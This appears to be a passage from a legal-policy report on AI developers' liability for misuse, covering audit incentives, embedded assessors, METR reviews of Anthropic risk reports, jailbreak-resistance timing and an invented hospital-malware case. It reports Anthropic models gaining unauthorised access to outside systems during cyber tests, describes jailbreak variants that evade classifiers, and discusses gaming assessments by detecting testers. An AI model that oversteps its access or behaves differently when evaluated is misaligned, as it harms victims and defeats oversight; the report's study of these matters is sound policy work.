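The broadest remedy would protect a company's candid criticism of itself even if the company never sent the document to anyone. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court protected the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff reviewed patients' care. Most courts have been reluctant to extend this protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, because companies have good reasons to conduct them anyway. Courts would probably also refuse to protect a red-team report written before a model's release.

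Viscusi wants new legal protection for companies' risk analyses, so that juries do not punish firms for thinking about safety. The earlier example shows why that might not be enough to get companies to test. If the developer could keep its test results secret, it would still expect to pay only $10 million for an attack, so it would not spend $15 million on a fix and would have no financial reason to run the test.

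A privilege is more useful if the developer doesn't know how expensive the fix will be. Suppose that it is equally likely to cost $2 million or $25 million. Without a privilege, the expected cost of testing and fixing is $6.4 million, compared with $4 million for staying ignorant. With one, the developer could fix the cheap weakness and ignore the expensive one, for an expected cost of

$1 million + 0.4 × (0.5 × $2 million + 0.5 × $10 million) = $3.4 million

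The developer would then run the test, and half of the possible attacks would never happen. But victims of the other half would lose their proof that the developer knew about the weakness and decided not to fix it, which is the conduct that punitive damages are meant to deter.

Schwarcz and colleagues oppose a privilege for security work done before a breach because they found little evidence that companies need it, and because it would deprive plaintiffs of important evidence. They would protect only the response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and perhaps add a rule like Rule 407 for security improvements. In return, companies would have to disclose specified technical facts about the breach. Applied to AI, this would leave red-team reports open to discovery but protect the engineers' account of why a jailbreak worked. If a fix had waited nine days for approval, a victim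 might never see an engineer's email complaining about the delay, but she would get the timestamps showing it.

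## Whether outside assessors can tell working safeguards from paper ones

Ball's private certifiers, the yearly auditors in Illinois and the inspectors that sceptics of paperwork call for would all need to be able to recognise a weak safeguard and willing to report it. The best evidence on willingness comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system was largely corrupt, even though the state recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate. Plants paid about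 $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit would have cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were apparently making up readings.

The researchers checked this by sending independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates from boiler chimneys, the ordinary auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent.

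Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how a random half of 473 plants were audited for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat $900 from a central pool. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

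False reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

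The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, though the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. About a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest audit of an AI developer may achieve less if nobody who reads it can impose penalties like these.

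Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. The random rechecks are probably the easiest part to copy. If each false reading has an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents ten readings will have at least one of them rechecked with probability

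1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

If an outside body reran a random fifth of the tests in a developer's safeguard report, it would have a roughly 90 percent chance of rerunning at least one of ten invented results, but only a 20 percent chance of rerunning a single invented one. One false result about an important classifier might be enough to make an ineffective safeguard look as if it works.

### Auditors that developers hire

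California's SB 813 is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. The text on GovBuddy lets an independent verification organization charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The organization must not depend on the developer for its operations or management, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The state's Government Operations Agency must also write procedures for suspending organizations over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor documentation.

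These rules are sensible, but they do not remove the main temptation, the hope of being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. Even if its contract promises the same fee whatever it finds, a bad report may cost it $10 million in future fees. The law does not stop developers from choosing their auditors, and it does not require anyone to recheck the auditors' work. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to settle its criteria, so it could still add random rechecks. It must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how safeguards fail, but their employers would have to meet whatever standard they recommend.

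The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry helps the state exclude auditors it has caught cheating, but it doesn't help much with catching them. Gujarat also certified its pollution auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best with a defined set of expectations. Pollution auditors had a legal limit for each chemical and a standard way of measuring it. Nobody has set a legal minimum for how many hours a safeguard must withstand a skilled attacker, so even an honest AI auditor may not know when to fail a developer.

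Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under an accord they signed with the White House in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies later agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

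Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The board meeting may be more useful to a victim than the auditor's appointment, because the minutes could show which weaknesses the directors had heard about and when.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside researchers work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent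 chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Its stated criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and would fail the independence rules for accountants, given its own disclosure of social ties to AI companies. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published the terms, and their lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism, but METR still depends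 on Anthropic for access.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on November 16, 2026. Two of them have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid on-site work, with OpenAI covering the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, with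 a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

If an assessor asks for a month of alert logs and OpenAI declines, the assessor's right to publish that refusal is very useful to plaintiffs, whose lawyers then know exactly what to request in discovery. The complete Transluce report will also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A judge could therefore order the company to produce the full version, and directors who receive it will find it hard to say they did not know about its findings.

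Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

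Von Arx's complaint about messages is serious. Cox's written policy on repeat infringers looked respectable until BMG obtained the managers' emails. An assessor who had seen only the policy and a presentation about it would probably have approved it. Staff messages are often the best evidence of whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alerts, and for now a plaintiff with a discovery order could see more of them than OpenAI's assessors can.

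Under another of OpenAI's conditions, reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), assessors should allow time to fix the weaknesses they find before publishing them. This protects the public from attackers who read the report. But a weakness may be gone by the time the report appears, so the assessor needs to record what the safeguard did on the day of the test as well as what it does at publication.

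The pilots will reveal little about misuse. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating by models, and Apollo is looking for attempts by models to subvert their controls. Even if both reports are favourable, OpenAI could not fairly use them as evidence that its classifiers stop criminals from building worms.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

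Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and keeps fuller versions private, so METR's reviews of them test whether an outsider can find problems that can't be seen in the public versions. The most relevant review, from October 2026, covered misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) rather than misuse, but reports on both risks rely on similar evidence, such as test results and the performance of monitoring systems.

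The "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low, in eight numbered claims according to the report's contents list. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

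That last finding is what a court would most want from an assessor. A juror who read only the public report would have overrated a safeguard, and people who could read the private report corrected the error. The review was fairly light, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

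Two other METR reviews, both about how far AI was automating research, also found problems. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. Every assessor should do the same, because a single final version can hide how much the client negotiated.

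In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. Neither statement is false, but a reader of the public one would have learned much less about how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended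 on the missing text.

These reviews show that a capable outsider with access to private documents can find errors and omissions. But they all come from one assessor, METR, and cover one company, Anthropic, which volunteered and so is probably not the kind of company that most needs checking. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. Anthropic may have been right, but nobody has repeated the assessments to find out, as engineering colleges did with the audits in Gujarat.

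Preparing evidence for an assessor can expose a gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its staff probably would not have found the fourth incident if METR had asked for a summary instead of raw material.

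### Timing how long a safeguard lasts

An assessor can also attack the safeguard directly instead of relying on the company's documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not depend on developers' fees, has done this with many models. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

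Both developers might have ticked the same box for "safeguards against biological misuse" on a checklist, but one system took more than 40 times as long to break as the other. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so even the seven-hour result doesn't mean that the safeguard was secure. That result is also hard to compare with the 30 hours or more in Anthropic's figures, because the testers, their tools and the definition of success all differed. The comparison is most useful when the same team attacks both systems. Even then, the team will have learned from the first system, which makes a longer time on the second more impressive.

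### Records that are hard to fake

When an outsider can't attack a safeguard directly, some records give a developer much less room to mislead than others. A developer can easily show that a test report existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. On the day of the test, it can compute a hash of the report, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file, and send it to someone outside the company. The hash doesn't show that the report is accurate, or that the company didn't also write less favorable ones. To address selective reporting, the developer could register each red-team exercise before it starts, so that an assessor can ask about any that never produced a report.

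Raw samples are harder for a developer to polish than summaries, provided that the assessor draws them. But a purely random sample is nearly useless for assessing misuse safeguards. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, 100 of them dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain a dangerous exchange about one time in ten. An assessor would do better to sample flagged conversations separately and to send its own dangerous requests through ordinary accounts. If a developer claims that its safeguards catch 95 percent of dangerous requests and the assessor sends 100, the safeguards should miss about five. If the claim were true, they would miss 15 or more in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests.

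The developer must not know which accounts belong to the assessor, because it could run a stricter classifier on those accounts. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. Researchers who measured the cars' emissions on the road helped expose this. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, while the colleges that rechecked their work came unannounced.

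Tests also need to be repeatable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatability and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If nobody can rerun a test, outsiders have to trust whoever ran it. A second assessor can try to reproduce the score if the developer keeps the prompts, grading rules and classifier version.

Incident logs are most credible when software writes each entry as the event happens and preserves the old text whenever somebody edits it. Outsiders also have records of many of these events, such as a researcher's email reporting a jailbreak or a submission held by the firm that runs the bounty programme. An assessor can pick 20 of these records at random and look for the matching entries in the log. If three are missing, the company's average time to fix a jailbreak is unreliable, because the missing cases may be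 the slow ones.

### Insurers as assessors

An insurer pays if a safeguard fails, so it has a reason to look closely that a hired auditor lacks. Cybersecurity insurers commonly ask applicants which precautions they use and consider the answers when deciding whether to offer cover and at what price. They often take the applicant's word at that stage, but they check the answers more rigorously after a loss.

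In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall and not for its servers. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. An AI developer that told an insurer its classifiers covered every product would face the same risk if logs showed that one product had run without them.

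This gives a developer a strong reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but it can hurt victims. If the insurer cancels the policy and the developer has little money, the person whose computers the worm destroyed may collect nothing. A law requiring insurance would need to specify whether the insurer must pay her first and then seek repayment from the developer.

Insurers may also decide not to assess AI risks. Since January 2026, standard policy wording in the United States has let them exclude claims over generative AI from general liability cover, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to review a red-team report about it. Insurers that do offer cover have to estimate their payouts rather than how much harm a model will do. If a legislature gave developers broad immunity for misuse, expected payouts would fall sharply even if the safeguards stayed just as weak, and insurers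 would have much less interest in testing them.

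## One invented case decided under each rule

In this invented case, set in 2029, a criminal gang uses an AI model to write malware and attack a hospital network. Ventilators and infusion pumps fail, 40 patients suffer serious injuries, and the attack ruins $1.2 billion of servers, scanners and other equipment. The gang gets the model to help by using a jailbreak that a researcher reported to the developer, with a working example, 40 days earlier. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the saved conversations show that it wrote code the gang could not have written.

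Suppose the model belongs to Developer A, which published a long safety protocol, commissioned a thorough red-team report before release and passed an outside audit five months before the attack. The company has no record that anyone acted on the researcher's report, and on day 40 the jailbreak still worked exactly as the researcher had described.

Now suppose the model belongs to Developer B, a start-up too small to fall under the state laws that require published frameworks and yearly audits. Its file is thinner, with a short red-team report, no protocol and no audit. But its logs show that staff triaged the researcher's report within a day, deployed a partial fix on day six and retested it on day eight. The new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak but missed a variant that spread the request over several conversations. Staff recorded this gap and left it open while they worked on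 a better classifier, because the only quick way to close it would have blocked much legitimate security work. The gang tried the reported jailbreak, failed, and found the variant after about 30 hours.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Probably liable | Probably not liable, but a jury could disagree | What the developer did in the 40 days |
| US product liability | Probably liable, if the model is a product | Could go either way | Whether a better classifier was feasible by the day of the attack |
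| EU directive | Probably liable to the patients, not to the hospital network | The same, but less certain | A weakness that the developer could have fixed was still open |
| SB 813 audit rule | Still probably liable | Still probably not liable | The audit came before the jailbreak report |
| Shield like Illinois SB 3444 | No shield | No shield | People directed the attack |
| Defence like that of Texas | No defence against the victims | No defence against the victims | Only the attorney general can use the statute |

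### Negligence and product liability

A judge could end the negligence case against either developer by ruling that the developer owed the victims no duty. Ramakrishnan cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which California's supreme court weighed the consequences for the community and decided that employers had no duty to stop workers from taking COVID-19 home to their families. A duty to act on a detailed report of a working jailbreak is much narrower than a duty to prevent all misuse, so a court would have less reason to fear the consequences of imposing it.

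If the case reaches a jury, A's 40 days of apparent inaction will probably decide it. The missing log doesn't prove that A did nothing, but the jailbreak still worked, and A has no notes to explain why. A's red-team report and audit are evidence of care at an earlier date. Punitive damages would depend on whether anyone at A read the emailed report, which the jury may never learn. If an engineer read it and set it aside, A may have consciously disregarded a known danger. If it sat unopened in a general inbox, A was careless but perhaps no worse.

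A's best argument is about causation. Its expert could testify that any quick fix would have left some variant open and that a gang this determined would have found it. The victims could answer that extra work makes some criminals give up or choose another target, and *Zuchowicz* would let a jury infer causation. Jurors are unlikely to excuse A for not attempting a fix just because it might have failed.

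B's case depends on why it left the gap open. Say that closing it would have cost B and its honest users $3 million over the 34 days between the partial fix and the attack. Counting only the property damage, the Hand formula requires the precaution if it would have removed a risk greater than

$3 million ÷ $1.2 billion = 0.25 percent

or 1 in 400. If the partial fix cost $200,000, A should have deployed one like it to remove a risk of only 1 in 6,000. Some of the $3 million is a cost to defenders. Ramakrishnan points out that a model with powerful hacking abilities may help people who protect computer systems more than it helps attackers, so blocking security work could have left other hospitals less safe.

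B would probably win on these figures if its staff wrote down a low estimate of the risk before the attack. It could still lose, because jurors would know the attack had happened, and Viscusi's experiments suggest that some would punish B for making the comparison at all. A jury could also reduce the hospital's compensation if the hospital had ignored warnings about old software.

A does no better in a product liability claim, where the classifier's design matters more than the staff's conduct. A classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak was feasible within days, and the victims would only have to show that it was worth its cost. A's protocol and audit describe procedures, and Ramakrishnan expects jurors in product cases to give procedures less attention than the finished product.

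B could win or lose because a safer design was available, but that design would have refused more legitimate work. In California, B would have to show that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks, and it could use the measurements from its retest to do so. A also has measurements, but they were taken before release, when nobody had yet broken the classifier.

A new statute could make A's documents more important. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on product liability, which is separate from its bill on catastrophic harm, would classify frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective, including the adequacy of the developer's safety protocols and pre-release testing. Jurors would have a reason to read A's protocol, but they would have to decide whether it was adequate when a working jailbreak could go unanswered for 40 days.

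### The EU directive

For the EU directive, the hospital is in Lyon instead. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected in May 2026, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and both developers released their models in 2028. The hospital network can't use the directive to recover any of the $1.2 billion, because the equipment was for professional use only. The 40 patients can claim, and so can a health insurer that has taken over a patient's claim by paying for her treatment.

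The missing update should decide the patients' claims against A. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect is due to a lack of software updates that were needed for safety and within its control. A ran the model on its own servers and could have updated the classifier at any time.

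A's argument about causation is also weaker in Lyon than in an American court. If a patient proves the defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. A would then have to prove that the gang would have succeeded anyway. A also couldn't reduce her compensation by blaming the hospital's poor security, because the hospital is a third party.

B's quick response doesn't excuse it, because the patients need not prove carelessness. The log hurts B because it proves that B knew about the gap, so B cannot argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. B would have to persuade the court that the public isn't entitled to expect a filter to stop criminals who spend 30 hours getting past it. The directive helps B a little, since a product isn't defective merely because a better version comes out later. If B deployed its improved classifier a week after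 the attack, the patients couldn't win on that fact alone.

### An audit, a shield and a red-teaming defence

California's SB 813 would let A tell the jury about its audit if the auditor used a standard identified under the law. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. The audit could therefore be good evidence that A had a procedure for handling jailbreak reports, but it can't show that staff followed it four months after the auditor left. B has no audit, but the law doesn't require one, so its logs carry the same weight as before.

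An earlier version of the bill might have produced an audit more relevant to this case. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version it considered in July 2026 provided for an advanced safety standard. Auditors applying that standard would have assessed whether a developer had adequate measures for responding to misuse and had followed its own protocols. Legislators removed the state-written standards in August, a change that BSA, the software trade group, welcomed. An audit under the earlier version would still have missed a report that arrived afterward, but the auditor might have noticed that A tended to ignore its inbox.

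Illinois's SB 3444 never became law, but another legislature could copy it. The $1.2 billion of damage exceeds the bill's $1 billion threshold, though the bill covers a cyberattack only if the conduct involved "no meaningful human intervention". The gang chose the hospital and directed the attack, so the bill would not protect either developer from liability, and ordinary negligence law would apply to both cases.

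Suppose instead that the gang typed a single instruction and the model did everything else over a weekend. A could then qualify for immunity, because it published its protocol and a report on the model's test results and followed the protocol until release. A did nothing about the jailbreak after release, but that would matter only if a court found it reckless. B deployed a fix in six days but published no protocol, so it would have no immunity and would have to defend itself before a jury unless it could use one of the bill's exceptions.

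Even then, A might have to pay the patients. Only forty were injured, fewer than the 100 that the bill requires, so read literally, the bill would bar the hospital's property claim but not the patients' claims. A would argue that the whole attack counts as one critical harm. It would also, oddly, be insisting that the damage was above $1 billion, when defendants normally argue for a lower figure.

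The same argument would help A much less in California, which has ruled out autonomy as a defence (California Legislature, 2025). Developers there can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), so its red-teaming defence would not help either developer against the tort claims of the patients and the hospital.

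The attorney general would probably lose against both developers even without the defence. The most relevant rule prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage crime or harm to others, and neither developer intended that. If the defence did matter, A would have as good a claim to it as B. The defence covers a defendant that discovers a violation through testing or through feedback from someone else, and it doesn't require the defendant to act on what it discovers, so reading the researcher's email might be enough.

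The statute could still help the victims. If one of them files a complaint on the attorney general's website, the office can demand that the developer describe the model's known limitations and how it monitors the model after release. B would have to disclose its gap, but A might have nothing to disclose. The victims' lawyers would be interested in A's answer if they could obtain it.

### Which records earned the most weight

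The dated response log mattered most. It is the main reason B would probably win the negligence case, and A would probably lose mainly because it had no such log. The log did B more harm than good only under the EU directive, and even there B would have struggled to hide the gap, because the gang's conversations showed it.

B's retest and its written reason for leaving the gap open rank second. Without them, B could say only that it had deployed a fix and that the fix had failed. The retest supports B's account of what a complete fix would have cost and helps B justify the design in California. These records rank below the log because they are also the victims' best evidence against B if the reason is poor.

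A's pre-release red-team report ranks third. It would be valuable if the victims claimed that A should never have released the model, and it makes A harder to portray as a company that didn't care about safety. But it doesn't cover a jailbreak that somebody found later. If the red team had tried a similar method and succeeded, the report would help the victims instead.

The audit certificate ranks fourth because it mostly confirms that A had written procedures, and A's problem is that nobody seems to have followed them. The published protocol comes last because in most of these claims it only states what A intended to do, and it could easily hurt A. If A promised in the protocol to assess every credible jailbreak report within five days, the victims' lawyer would probably read that promise to the jury.

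A shield like the Illinois bill would nearly reverse this order in any case it covered. The protocol and the summary of test results would come first because A couldn't get immunity without them. The response log would matter only to the question of recklessness.

### Facts that would reverse a result

A could avoid liability if the gang had attacked on day three. Even a diligent company might not have had a fix in place by then, since Anthropic has estimated that deploying a new classifier can take days. A would still look disorganised, but the victims would struggle to show that its silence made any difference. They would face the same difficulty if the gang could have got equally good code from a model that anyone can download.

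The quality of the researcher's report also matters. A vague email such as "your filters are broken", with no example, would give A much weaker notice than a working prompt would, and a jury might excuse A for not replying.

B would probably lose the negligence case if closing the gap had cost $100,000 instead of $3 million. At that cost, B would have had to close it under the Hand formula if doing so removed a risk of more than 1 in 12,000. B would also struggle to defend itself if someone had written "revisit on Friday" in its log and nobody had done so. A decision to accept a risk for a week is much easier to defend than one that lasted 34 days because people forgot about it.

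The results would change most if the developer had published the model's weights. The developer could not have forced a fix on a copy running on the gang's own computers, so a slow response would matter much less, and under the EU directive it might no longer count as controlling the updates. It would also have no saved conversations to show which model the gang had used. If the victims could prove that some other way, the dispute would be over whether the developer should have published the weights at all. A's pre-release red-team report would then be the most important record in the case, and B's response log would matter very little.
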